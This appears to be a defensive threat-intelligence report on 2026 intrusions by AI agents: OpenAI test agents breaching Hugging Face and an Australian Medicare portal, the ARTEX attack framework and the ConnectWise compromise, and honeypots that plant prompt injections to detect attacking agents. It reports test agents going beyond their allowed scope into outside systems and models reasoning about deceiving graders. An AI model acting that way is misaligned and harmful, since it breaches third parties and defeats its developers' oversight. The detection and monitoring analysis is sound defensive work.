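Two other developers have had similar cases. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed that its models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* mentions that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a security test in May, and calls this the first known case of its kind. That claim is doubtful because Anthropic's tests went back to April, and two sentences in a regional news outlet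 are weak evidence for the rest.

The table uses Australian dates for Medicare. A dash marks a detail missing from these accounts.

| Case | Act | Discovery, and by whom | Notice to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, around 13 July, about 2 days after the break-in; OpenAI recognised its agents on 20 July, after 9 days | 20 July, the day OpenAI made the connection |
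| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August, after about 54 days | 10 September, about 29 days after discovery; staff saw it on 11 September |
| New South Wales government | – | OpenAI | Within 48 hours |
| Three organisations, Anthropic's models | From April | Anthropic, by 30 July; at least three months for the earliest | Public disclosure on 30 July |
| Three companies, Google's model | May | – | – |

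Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have detected the intrusion on its own, and its intrusion was also by far the noisiest. An agent that reads a few files from an old statistics server in under an hour leaves much less evidence for defenders to find.

### Why the victim can't settle it alone

On 16 July, Hugging Face described an adversary. By the end of the month, one of its investigators, Adrien Carreira, was saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). The description changed after OpenAI explained the agents' task, although the recorded commands were the same.

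The agents' choice of data had given one hint about intent. According to an account quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with the hacking tests. A thief after money would probably have wanted more, but a rival developer might want the same five datasets, and a patient spy might first take something of little interest. A victim should contain the intrusion in the same way whatever the motive, and wait to judge intent until someone produces the agents' instructions.

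The developer has those instructions but may not know there is anything to look for. Evidence of the Medicare intrusion was in OpenAI's records for almost two months before anyone searched them for this kind of behaviour. A victim's report greatly narrows the search by supplying a time and a target. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it could also have searched its records for test runs that had connected to Hugging Face the previous weekend. A similar search would be sensible whenever a developer hears of an unexplained attack by agents.

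The developer and the victim also have to be able to reach each other. OpenAI and Hugging Face already dealt with each other, and a routine request to replace credentials solved the case within a day. Services Australia, by contrast, received an unsolicited email at night. The traceable agents that the NCSC recommends would help a victim reach the developer, provided the victim notices the intrusion.

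### New monitoring, and what critics made of it

OpenAI has extended monitoring of agents' written reasoning and actions to training and tests of its most advanced models, aiming to cover every workload in which a model has tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of an alert. The most serious alerts page a responder at any hour, and if the teams can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also adding sensors on its machines, decoys that should trigger an alarm, and tools for stopping a whole class of tests at once.

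Those time limits would have made a difference on 19 July, when OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the first alert. Under the limits, they would have had to decide soon after 13:00 UTC, before the agents read 956 stored secrets at 14:43. The limits might not have helped on 27 June, when responders understood the alert and considered the activity acceptable. To address such cases, OpenAI plans to define which behaviours always require escalation, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs.

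OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the models wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the automated graders. But OpenAI tuned its searches in hindsight, and its report gives no false-positive rate for the monitor. That omission is serious because there are billions of runs to check.

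The company has also apologised to Australia and set up a task force there. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that an alarm now sounds if a model under test uses the internet in an unexpected way. He credited the alarm with the 48-hour notice to New South Wales, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face intrusion and found no similar cases on Australian sites.

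The Decoder reports that METR has called for investigators independent of the developer to examine the root causes of such incidents. They would need deep access and could take weeks or months. They would check, for instance, whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes address that. Schneier asks why the United States hasn't charged OpenAI under its computer-crime law, and suggests imagining the reaction if the model had been Chinese. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told reporters that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

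In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare case, including mandatory reporting within a fixed time. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out that until such a law is in force, developers decide for themselves whether to disclose these incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a duty to report. The government hasn't yet said what the deadline will be or exactly which behaviour companies will have to report.

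A deadline that starts when the developer discovers an intrusion could have eliminated most of the 29 days that OpenAI took to notify Services Australia, but none of the 54 days before the discovery. It could also discourage developers from searching their logs, since they would only have to report the intrusions they found. The review's proposal for independent evaluation of models may help if the evaluators also check whether developers review their own logs.

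## August to November 2026: intrusions with ARTEX and similar frameworks

Attackers began using ARTEX, a free framework for running AI agents that break into computer systems, while OpenAI was still finding out where its own agents had been. ARTEX appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in July 2026. Its developer offered it for penetration testing, in which a company has people attack its own systems to find weaknesses. The group behind GTG-1002 had built its own framework a year earlier, but ARTEX users only have to download theirs and connect it to a model.

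### How ARTEX works

ARTEX contains no language model. It coordinates several specialised agents and passes their questions to an outside model of the operator's choice. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026) and *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describe its parts, which fit together roughly like this:

1. The operator states in ordinary language what to attack. A goals model breaks this down into objectives that the software can check.
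2. A planner agent reads the record of what the agents have tried so far and chooses the next task.
3. A worker agent carries out the task with ordinary testing tools and reads the target's response.
4. The worker updates two linked records, one of the target's domains, servers and services, the other of goals, steps and weaknesses found.
5. Each update makes the planner choose again, until the agents reach the objective.
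6. A reporter agent tells the operator what worked and how to repeat it.

Unlike an ordinary scanner, which sends the same requests however the target responds, ARTEX uses a model that reads each response, including error messages, and can suggest a different method. A defender who blocks one attempt should therefore expect another, perhaps within a minute.

Microsoft found that ARTEX relies on existing tools and techniques, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). Some of those tools send recognisable strings, but attackers can change both the strings and the addresses they connect from. A rule that looks for the strings takes little effort to write and will catch attackers who leave them unchanged.

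The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert issued on 13 November, lists Claude and GPT among the models that work with ARTEX. But on the attackers' own installations, the FBI found mostly Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash family, which showed no observable safeguards when the operator presented the work as a penetration test. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore had no sessions to examine for most of these attacks.

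### From a public release to an FBI alert

According to the FBI, malicious use had begun by August. Attackers took personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, apparently for money. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the security company CrowdStrike thought the suspect was probably based in China. He allegedly used ARTEX with Claude Code.

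On 8 October the developer, who goes by Autumn-27, withdrew the code after reports of abuse. He denied responsibility for crimes committed with it, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). By then it was too late to matter much, because other people had copies. The company Infrawatch later counted more than 130 variants, and the Chinese security company ThreatBook claimed ownership of ARTEX and began selling a commercial version. (Microsoft doesn't link ThreatBook to the attacks.)

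CrowdStrike observed about 45 attacks by agents in September and 126 in October, with the month not quite over. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports these figures, which cover only the attacks CrowdStrike could see and don't show how it attributed them to agents. By late November Microsoft had named four Chinese and two North Korean groups that used ARTEX. Attackers also used similar frameworks, including CAIRN, PentAGI and HexStrike AI.

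The FBI warns that ARTEX is good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals, old services and the servers behind mobile apps. An agent can try hundreds of possibilities that a human intruder might find too tedious to check. A company that monitors only its main website and its finance system could miss the whole attack.

### The ConnectWise compromise

ConnectWise sells software to firms that manage other companies' computers. Customers give its Cloud Backup service standing permission to work in their tenant, which is their separate area in Microsoft's cloud. The application signs in as a machine identity, with its own credential, so nobody types a password or approves a prompt. Anyone who steals that credential can try it in every tenant that has granted the application access.

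| Date, 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| September | Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state, starts using ARTEX against what grows to hundreds of organisations |
| 10–14 October | The group guesses passwords at eight organisations and fails |
| 15 October | ConnectWise notices suspicious activity. The security company Huntress sees an application give itself the highest administrator role in one tenant |
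| 16 October | ConnectWise publishes its first notice. Huntress has confirmed unauthorised sign-ins in 162 tenants |
| 17 October | Huntress finds sign-in activity from the attacking address in almost 1,000 tenants, with successes in more than 300 |
| 21 October | Microsoft attributes the attack to Storm-0940 |
| 22 October | ConnectWise says that it has begun restoring the service in phases |

The published dates conflict slightly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) reports that ConnectWise discovered the unauthorised access to its application identities on 17 October, but Computer Crime Research Center's *Microsoft Ties ConnectWise Cloud Backup Supply Chain Attack to China-Linked Storm-0940* (2026) reports that the company disclosed it on the 16th. The notice of the 16th, quoted in CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft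 says*, mentioned only "recent attempts of unauthorized access". The company probably suspected a theft on the 16th and confirmed it a day later. It hasn't explained how the attackers got the credentials.

In some tenants the attackers went on to map the environment and change application credentials, identities, groups and administrator roles. Some of Storm-0940's attacks went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

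### Two attacks behind one number

Microsoft published its findings in *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026). According to its summary, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026), the group made 2,900 attempts a minute against more than 2,250 tenants. Much of the press repeated this. At that rate, one attempt on each tenant would take 47 seconds.

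IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026) reports the two numbers for different activities. The password guessing peaked at 2,900 a minute on 11 October. Between 10 and 14 October, the group made more than 151,000 failed attempts to sign in to 327 accounts at eight organisations. Microsoft saw no successful sign-in and no change to any directory as a result.

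Microsoft calls this password spraying, which usually means trying a few common passwords on many accounts to avoid locking any of them. Storm-0940 instead averaged about 460 failures per account, and almost 98% of the activity ran into lockouts. This was a poor way to guess passwords, and any rule that counts failed sign-ins should have caught it.

The group used the stolen application credentials to try to sign in more than 200 times in under four minutes. This rate, a little over 50 a minute, was less than a fiftieth of the guessing rate, but some of the attempts succeeded. A team that ranked the two activities by volume would have wrongly prioritized the guessing.

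The FBI also writes that the compromise "enabled access to" more than 2,250 tenants, whereas Microsoft reports attempts on that many and says most of the group's targeting failed. The FBI cites the same source for this figure as for the three-hour intrusions, which are Microsoft's finding, so it probably doesn't have a separate count. It may have meant only that the stolen credentials made access possible. Huntress's figure of more than 300 tenants is a better guide to successes, though it covers only what Huntress could see. Microsoft cautions that even a successful sign-in doesn't prove that anyone took data.

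### A rule for each viewpoint

One customer might find only one or two of the hostile sign-ins in its log. Each used a valid credential, and the application signs in regularly anyway, so a rule that counts sign-ins won't help. The customer can look for three other things:

- **A new network.** The customer can raise an alert when an application signs in from a network range it has never used there. This will also go off when the vendor moves its servers, and a call to the vendor settles it.
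- **A new secret.** A secret is in effect an application's password. The attackers planted new ones that would last until 2028. They would probably keep working after ConnectWise had replaced its stolen credentials, because the attackers had added them inside the customers' tenants. Any new secret on an existing application should produce an alert, and an analyst can compare it with planned renewals.
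- **A self-assigned administrator role.** Microsoft's Defender product already has an alert for an application that makes itself Global Administrator, the highest role. A backup service has almost no honest reason to do this, so one event is enough, and the company can let software disable the application before an analyst has looked.

The new-network rule could fire at the first hostile sign-in. The other two fire only after the attacker has started making changes, but they also work when the attacker connects from a familiar network range.

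A security company with many customers can see patterns that aren't visible from a single tenant. Huntress, for example, noticed that the sign-ins moved through tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart. Such a company could raise an alert when the same application signs in from the same unfamiliar address at three customers within ten minutes.

Microsoft, as the cloud provider, can watch all the tenants at once. It should count the tenants that an application reaches from a network range new to that application, because a plain count of tenants would also flag a backup service that may legitimately connect to thousands every night. With a threshold of 20 tenants in five minutes, the rule would fire after about 24 seconds if each of the 200 sign-ins went to a different tenant. If the attackers tried all four of the stolen credentials they were using in each tenant, the sign-ins covered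 only 50 tenants, and the rule would need about a minute and a half.

At the same pace, an attacker would need between 45 minutes and three hours to get through all 2,250 tenants. A provider that blocked the credentials as soon as the rule fired would protect about 99% of the customers on the list. The block would also stop everybody's backups for a while, but that seems acceptable when the alternative is leaving an attacker with administrator rights.

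Another clue was that the application sign-ins came from the same network range as the failed guessing, so eight organisations had the attackers' range in their logs from 10 October. Addresses are near the bottom of Bianco's pyramid because attackers can easily change them, but Storm-0940 hadn't changed its own. If those organisations had shared the range that day, ConnectWise's customers could have searched for it before 15 October.

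Microsoft advises customers who receive such an alert to save their sign-in and audit logs before they change anything. According to Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026), the FBI adds that this must not delay urgent containment, and it wants logs for the ConnectWise case searched back to at least 1 October. A team can usually follow both agencies' advice by disabling the application's connection at once, then copying the logs before removing secrets and roles. Since Microsoft dates the wider campaign to September, a company with older logs should search those too.

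### Behavioural signs of an attacking agent

Researchers have tried to describe how an agent's activity appears in a victim's logs. Microsoft mentions bursts of varied requests, rapid retries and jumps between stages of an attack. The FBI lists permission checks that take less than a second. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (2026), by Dekel and Fakterman of Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, describes attackers who used standard tools but left "distinct operational traces". Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), summarised in @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX* (2026), gives the most detailed timings.

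In one of Google's cases, an agent checking permissions in an Amazon cloud account produced 27 log events in 23 seconds. In Microsoft's cloud, an agent wrote and deleted a test file in 330 to 400 milliseconds. Another intrusion left 240 log events, including errors that suggest several sub-agents working towards the same goal were overwriting each other's changes. When something failed, ARTEX rewrote its scripts and tried to run them another way.

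Many of these signs also fit software that involves no AI:

| Sign | Example | Would an ordinary script leave it? |
|---|---|---|
| Burst of permission checks | 27 events in 23 seconds | Yes, and so would a security scanner |
| Test write and deletion in under a second | 330 to 400 milliseconds | Yes |
| Targets in sorted order at short intervals | ConnectWise customers | Yes, this is typical of one |
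| Quick jumps between attack stages | From a search for exposed secrets to stolen data in five minutes | Yes, if somebody had prepared every stage |
| Workers that undo each other's changes | Errors among the 240 log events | Sometimes, if two copies run at once |
| New code after an error | Rewritten scripts | Rarely; a script can switch to a prepared fallback but can't write a new one |
| Similar delays before small and large changes | 40 to 101 seconds in a ransomware attack | No, but a person copying from a chatbot might |
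| Traces of a model in the code | Placeholders and boastful titles | Yes, if a model wrote the script |

As in the GTG-1002 case, speed shows only that the activity was automated. A language model usually takes at least a second or two to choose its next step, so steps less than half a second apart probably came from a script, though an agent may have written it a moment earlier. The 2,900 password guesses a minute look scripted for the same reason.

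An analyst can learn more from how an attacker recovers from errors. Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (2026) describes a September attack that the security company Bitdefender investigated. The attacker ran a command, repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later, changed one part of it 49 seconds after that, and rewrote it for a different Windows tool after another 47 seconds. A person would normally need longer for the rewrite than for the small edit. The next nine retries also came 40 to 101 seconds apart, whatever the size of the change, but the attacker took minutes to begin new tasks.

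Bitdefender concluded that a person chose the tasks and a model handled the retries. The timings support the model's role well, but they don't show that an agent sent the commands. A person who pasted each error into a chatbot and copied the answer back could produce similar delays. The timings also cover only about a dozen intervals from one attack.

Traces in the code are even weaker evidence of an agent. In June, Huntress found a script titled "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED" that an intruder had used to map a company's accounts. According to The Hacker News' *Attacker Uses Suspected AI-Generated PowerShell Script to Map Active Directory* (2026), it contained placeholder text, five successive methods for finding one server, and cheerful coloured output. A model had almost certainly written the script, but the intruder had signed in with stolen credentials and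 could have run it himself.

Sophos's alerts show that harmless coding agents also change methods after a block, so on an engineer's laptop this behaviour is weak evidence of an attack. It is much stronger evidence on a server where nobody runs agents, or when it comes from an account that has previously only made backups.

For the same reason, a rule for permission checks works better if it is based on one account's history. A company could raise an alert when an account makes 20 such checks within 30 seconds and has never done so before. In Google's example, the alert would fire after about 17 seconds. It would also catch ordinary scripts that a thief runs with a stolen key. Most false alarms would come from new deployment tools and security scanners, which the team can approve by name.

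### Agents, or a script and an operator?

Microsoft writes that AI agents acting for Storm-0940 used the stolen application credentials to sign in to customers' tenants. Huntress describes "scripted tooling, steered by an operator", and interpreted the sorted order of the sign-ins and the short gaps between them as signs of a script working through a list of targets. But Huntress also says in *AI, Scripts, Operator* that its evidence is consistent with Microsoft's account, so the two companies disagree less than their wording suggests.

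Both could easily be right. Agents often write a script and run it, which makes sense for trying the same credential in 2,250 places, because asking a model to decide on each sign-in would be slower and cost more. The customers' logs would look the same whether an agent or a person had written the script.

The attackers' own records could settle the matter. CrowdStrike recovered some from a different ARTEX campaign, in which a Chinese group it calls Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days. The records show a person giving the agents orders in Chinese, such as to find Windows machines without CrowdStrike's software. The agents sometimes ran more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with up to 40 for an intruder typing by hand. So that campaign had both a human operator and agents. CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop that the group had compromised about 140 of the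 targets, but in its own report it confirmed activity after the break-in at only nine organisations.

The difference hardly matters in the first hour of a response, because the customer has to disable the application, save the logs, and remove the planted secrets and roles, no matter who or what put them there.

When a stolen credential stops working, an AI agent may try another route within a minute, using anything else it has stolen. A fixed script would keep failing until somebody changed it. If a team closes one account, investigates for an hour and then closes the next, an agent has time to create a third. The team should therefore list every credential the attacker could have reached and block them all at the same time.

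The search after an intrusion also differs between scripts and agents. A script probably did the same thing in every tenant, so what an analyst learns in one applies to the rest. Agents may have used a new secret in one tenant and a new account in another, so an analyst has to examine each tenant separately. Victims usually can't tell in the first hour whether they are dealing with a script or an agent, so it is safer to plan for an agent.

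### How much time defenders have

In the campaign that overlaps with Storm-0940's, attackers typically took about four hours to get from the first compromised account to deep access, and Google's fastest case took 15 minutes. In another case, Microsoft saw an agent go from searching public code for exposed secrets to taking data from a store of passwords and keys in five minutes. The Hacker News reports that an AI-assisted cloud attack investigated by the incident response company Sygnia took about 72 hours to go from first access to broad compromise.

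A SOC that starts work on a serious alert within 30 minutes still has time to stop the four-hour and 72-hour attacks if the alert comes early, but not the five-minute one, however skilled its analysts are. Automatic blocking makes sense for the few events with almost no innocent explanation, such as the self-assigned administrator role. Blocking every burst of permission checks would mostly interrupt the company's own engineers.

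Limits already in place also helped. Some of the agents in Google's cases lacked the permissions they needed, and endpoint protection stopped others from moving between machines. One group abused a business application's notification feature to send test emails to more than 1,300 employees. No malware scanner would have flagged that, but a cap on recipients would have stopped most of the messages.

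### If attackers slow down

Google, quoted by Help Net Security, judges that these frameworks currently "trade stealth for velocity". They generate a lot of traffic and leave recognisable code, which makes them easier to catch. The NCSC concluded almost the same in its advice of 24 November, and both expect this trade-off to change as the tools improve.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of its report of 16 November, so between February and May 2027. In September, Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous pipeline against real targets, as Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports. By November, it had evidence of a system that compared web applications before and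 after a security fix, worked out the flaw, wrote an attack and launched it without a person involved.

It will be hard to judge whether the forecast has come true, because the answer depends heavily on what counts as sophisticated. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that the agents in one ARTEX campaign pursued 292 objectives without further instructions from the operator. That is already close to full autonomy, but the campaign, which aimed to steal cryptocurrency, earned nothing. The agents sometimes mistook a successful server response for a successful theft.

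The forecast about stealth is more important for detection and more plausible, because an attacker can tell agents to wait between steps. At 40 commands an hour, work that ARTEX can do in one hour would take about a day and a half. That is too slow for a thief who expects the victim to cancel a stolen key by the evening, but probably not for a spy, since agents don't get bored and one operator can run many slow intrusions at the same time.

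The rules that count events per minute would then fail first. Google also expects fewer clues that AI was involved. But the customer's rules for the ConnectWise case don't depend on speed. An agent still has to add a secret or create an account to keep its access to a tenant after the vendor replaces a stolen credential, and the log entry looks the same however long the agent waited.

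## Autumn 2026: how intelligence about agent attacks is gathered and shared

ConnectWise's customers knew what to look for because Microsoft and Huntress had seen the attack in other companies' tenants and published what they saw. Model providers can do the same with their account data, but only for attackers who use their models. Other researchers set up decoys, examine servers that attackers leave open by mistake, and scan the internet for attackers' software.

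### A decoy that gives orders to its visitors

In late 2024 almost nobody had seen an attacker's agent outside a laboratory. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, went looking for some on behalf of Palisade Research, which studies the dangers of AI. They put decoy servers that accept remote sign-ins at ten addresses in several countries, with tempting names such as gov-defense-dev.il. Most visitors to such a server are scripts and a few are people, so the researchers needed a way to tell agents from both:

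1. The sign-in banner, some files and the output of common commands contain a message addressed to a language model. It asks the visitor to run a made-up command, cat8193. This is a prompt injection aimed at the attacker.
2. One version asks the visitor to add the name of the first US president. A script only sends what its programmer wrote, so it won't answer.
3. If the visitor complies, the decoy asks for a poem about its original purpose, in the hope of learning the attacker's instructions.
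4. The software measures how long each answer takes. The researchers' own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, and a person needs longer to read the message and type.

Most scripts also took less than 1.7 seconds, so the timing only helps to rule out people, and the hidden message is needed to rule out scripts.

In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight potential agents. One of the eight obeyed the message with a median response time of 1.7 seconds but didn't reveal its instructions. Another also obeyed but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov suspect it was a person playing along. The count could also be too low, because an agent that ignored the message would look like a script.

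Developers have since trained models to resist injected instructions, which protects attackers' agents too. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) therefore built decoys that request information the way a real service might. One imitates an MCP server that hands out access keys. To get them, the agent has to name its model when it connects and write a short record explaining its planned change, which different models write differently. The decoy also delays a response to see when the agent software times out, and checks whether the agent later signs in with a password that its software had masked.

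These traps identified the right model among 15 candidates in at least 90% of cases, and the right agent software among four in 92%. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the names became unreliable, but the agents' writing still helped identify them. But a real attacker may use a model outside those 15, and a classifier that picks the closest match will then misidentify it.

Agents can also learn to avoid honeypots. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which a hacking agent recognised 97% of open-source honeypots when its prompt listed the signs to look for, compared with 19% without the list. *Honeyval* (2026) let the agents in its tests report a honeypot and leave. If attackers add a list of signs to their prompts, honeypots will record fewer attacks even if the real number is rising.

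### The memory of ARTEX agents

Amazon's CJ Moses reports that from 3 October to 5 November 2026, the company's decoy network MadPot captured requests from ARTEX agents that contained the agents' operating memory. The decoys looked like services that companies use to access language models, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. This probably explains the leak, because an agent that mistakes a decoy for a working model service sends it the whole conversation so far, which usually only a model provider can see.

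In the largest campaign, agents looked for exposed AI applications, took the API keys stored in them, checked that the keys worked and added them to a shared pool. This pool paid for the model calls used to find more keys. The agents' records listed hundreds of targets. Many ran gateways such as LiteLLM and One API, which can hold keys for several providers. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* lists default administrator passwords, unfinished installations and exposed configuration files among the ways in.

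The memory also contained the operators' instructions. Agents had to work through countries in a fixed order, prefer companies' production sites to personal projects, and grade each stolen credential by the access it gave. They also had to avoid mainland China and government domains and send all traffic through proxies. Attackers in a separate campaign used live deepfakes to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

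Amazon attributes the campaigns with moderate confidence to several groups linked to China. Its evidence includes simplified Chinese in the prompts, Chinese time zones and the choice of targets. An attacker could fake all of this, but has little reason to plant false clues in a memory he doesn't know he is leaking.

The agents' claims of success are more doubtful. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* notes that Amazon couldn't verify what the agents claimed to have achieved on other people's systems. ARTEX agents have also mistaken failures for successes before. The hundreds of organisations named should therefore be warned, but they aren't confirmed victims. Amazon says it notified the customers who might be affected.

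In December, Amazon's cloud business published a study based on twelve months of MadPot data. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports that attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter to 6.2 million in the third. Attempts against other technologies rose by about 80%. New decoys received their first AI exploit after a median of 107 minutes, compared with 19.5 hours in 2024. These figures show how soon an exposed server is targeted, but not how many attackers there are, because one script can make many attempts.

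In one recorded attack, a visitor read the tool descriptions on a decoy MCP server and used a tool to steal planted credentials 348 milliseconds later. It then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* reports that Amazon judged, again with moderate confidence, that this was an autonomous agent, because a person would have needed hours to understand the tools and a fixed script couldn't have used tools it didn't know. The 348-millisecond delay counts against that conclusion, since models rarely choose that fast, while prepared code that looks for tool names containing "credential" could. Better evidence for an agent is that the visitor tried five ways of getting the data out and paused for 30 to 68 seconds when it changed strategy.

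### Servers that attackers left open

Unit 42 learned about another campaign because an agent made a mistake. A Chinese-speaking attacker used Telegram to give orders to Hermes Agent, a free agent program, which used DeepSeek as its model. In response to one order, the agent started a file server in its home directory instead of a separate folder. Anyone who found the server could read the attacker's configuration files, API keys, target lists, command history and session logs.

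Unit 42 published its findings on 30 July 2026. The attacker had tried to exploit more than 460 targets, with three confirmed data thefts, and the logs show which parts the agent did:

| Operation | Run by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow, a tool for building AI applications | Agent | Found 84 servers and one vulnerable version; failed because the server lacked a setting that the attack requires |
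| n8n, a tool for automating office work | Agent | Probed about 40 of 25,209 servers in China and found three vulnerable versions; failed because their forms required a sign-in |
| Citrix NetScaler, a remote-access gateway | Person | Took data from three organisations |
| Marimo, a programming notebook | Person | Ran commands on 11 servers |

All the confirmed successes were manual. The agent showed real ability in choosing n8n by itself after giving up on Langflow, but it didn't get into anything. Unit 42 writes that the agent failed narrowly because different settings would have let it in, but that is true of most failed attacks, including those by ordinary scripts. "Overall, they weren't very successful," Andy Piazza of Unit 42 said in IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*.

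An open server can also lack the most important files. This attacker had deleted a list of further targets, and the logs of his work with OpenAI's Codex were lost.

Google's evidence for exploit_agent, the system that turns security fixes into attacks without human involvement, also came from an exposed server. According to Help Net Security, the server also held data stolen from victims, scripts for guessing passwords, and scripts for removing other attackers' backdoors. A configuration file had comments in Russian, one of which labelled some of the model keys as for an exploit_agent "pilot". The victims' data suggests the attackers were interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. The stolen data makes it much more likely that this was a real operation than an experiment, but it doesn't prove that exploit_agent stole the data.

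Researchers learn most when they have both the attacker's records and the victim's. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) examines a cloud intrusion for which both were available, because the operator's logs had leaked. With both sets of logs, an analyst can see which traces a known agent action leaves instead of guessing from the timing.

### Counting ARTEX consoles

Operators control ARTEX through a web console, and many of these consoles can be reached by anyone on the internet. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 1,465 hosts with an exposed console in early November. About 650 were in two blocks of identically configured machines, leaving roughly 815 installations that look distinct, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*. The FBI's alert of 13 November put the number of hosts at more than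 1,600, a figure that also came from Censys, according to reporting relayed by The Vanguard USA. The security company Arete was tracking about 4,100 addresses "potentially" hosting ARTEX.

The numbers are hard to compare because one installation can have several addresses, and a loose test for ARTEX will match more machines than a strict one. They also don't show how many criminals use ARTEX, because it is also a tool for legitimate testing, and a scan doesn't show who owns the targets or whether they agreed to be tested. On 155 of the 1,465 hosts, Censys found at least one other product that it classes as a threat, such as a control server for malware. This makes those 155 more suspicious, but professional testers use some of the same products. A scan also undercounts installations because it misses every console behind a password-protected network.

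Lake (2026) argues in *ARTEX and AI Attack Tools* that threat intelligence has to start from first-party data such as these scans, which her company, Censys, sells. Scans can correct an impression based only on published attacks. They are most useful to a SOC as a source of leads. A connection from one of these hosts is worth checking, but it doesn't justify much more than that.

### Why researchers meet careless attackers first

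An attacker who locks his console, avoids decoys and keeps his files private won't appear in any of this evidence. Cisco Talos has collected prompt logs that coding agents leave on attackers' machines, and writes that it can do this because "actors make mistakes and chatbots leave artifacts".

The effect on what researchers see can be large. Suppose 100 careless and 100 careful attackers use agents, and researchers find an open server for 20% of the careless ones and 1% of the careful ones. Careless attackers will then make up 20 of the 21 cases they can study, or about 95%, although only half of all the attackers are careless. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft* reports that in early November Censys found 32 open directories on its 1,465 ARTEX hosts, or about one for every 46. That count covers only hosts with an exposed console.

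Such a sample probably makes attackers look less competent than they are. Piazza also told IT Brew that most AI attacks his team sees are not very successful. That may be partly because successful attacks are harder to detect. But published cases could also exaggerate how many attacks run without a person. In the Hermes case, the agent itself opened the server, which suggests that attackers who leave more to their agents may expose themselves more often.

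Decoys mostly attract attackers who try every server they find. A spy who wants one ministry's mail has no reason to visit a fake LiteLLM gateway. The victims' own logs are still the best source of intelligence on such attackers, if somebody notices the intrusion.

### From a decoy to a local rule

Suppose the garden-tool company uses a LiteLLM gateway to give its agents access to models. Amazon's finding about stolen keys could reach its SOC like this:

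1. **Observation.** A decoy records an agent taking API keys from a gateway and testing them.
2. **Technique.** An analyst maps this to a catalogue. ATT&CK has an entry for unsecured credentials, which fits the theft, and another for hijacking a victim's computing resources, which fits the use of the keys.
3. **Machine-readable record.** The analyst writes the finding in a format such as STIX, a common standard for exchanging threat intelligence, so that other companies' software can load it.
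4. **Alert.** Amazon warns its customers, and a government agency or sharing group tells everybody else.
5. **Local rule.** The company asks what the theft would look like in its own logs. Its model keys should only ever be used from the gateway's address, so it raises an alert when a provider records a call from anywhere else.

A simplified record for step 3, with an invented address, might look like this:

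```
type:        indicator
pattern:     network address = 203.0.113.7
valid from:  3 October 2026
confidence:  60
technique:   unsecured credentials
```

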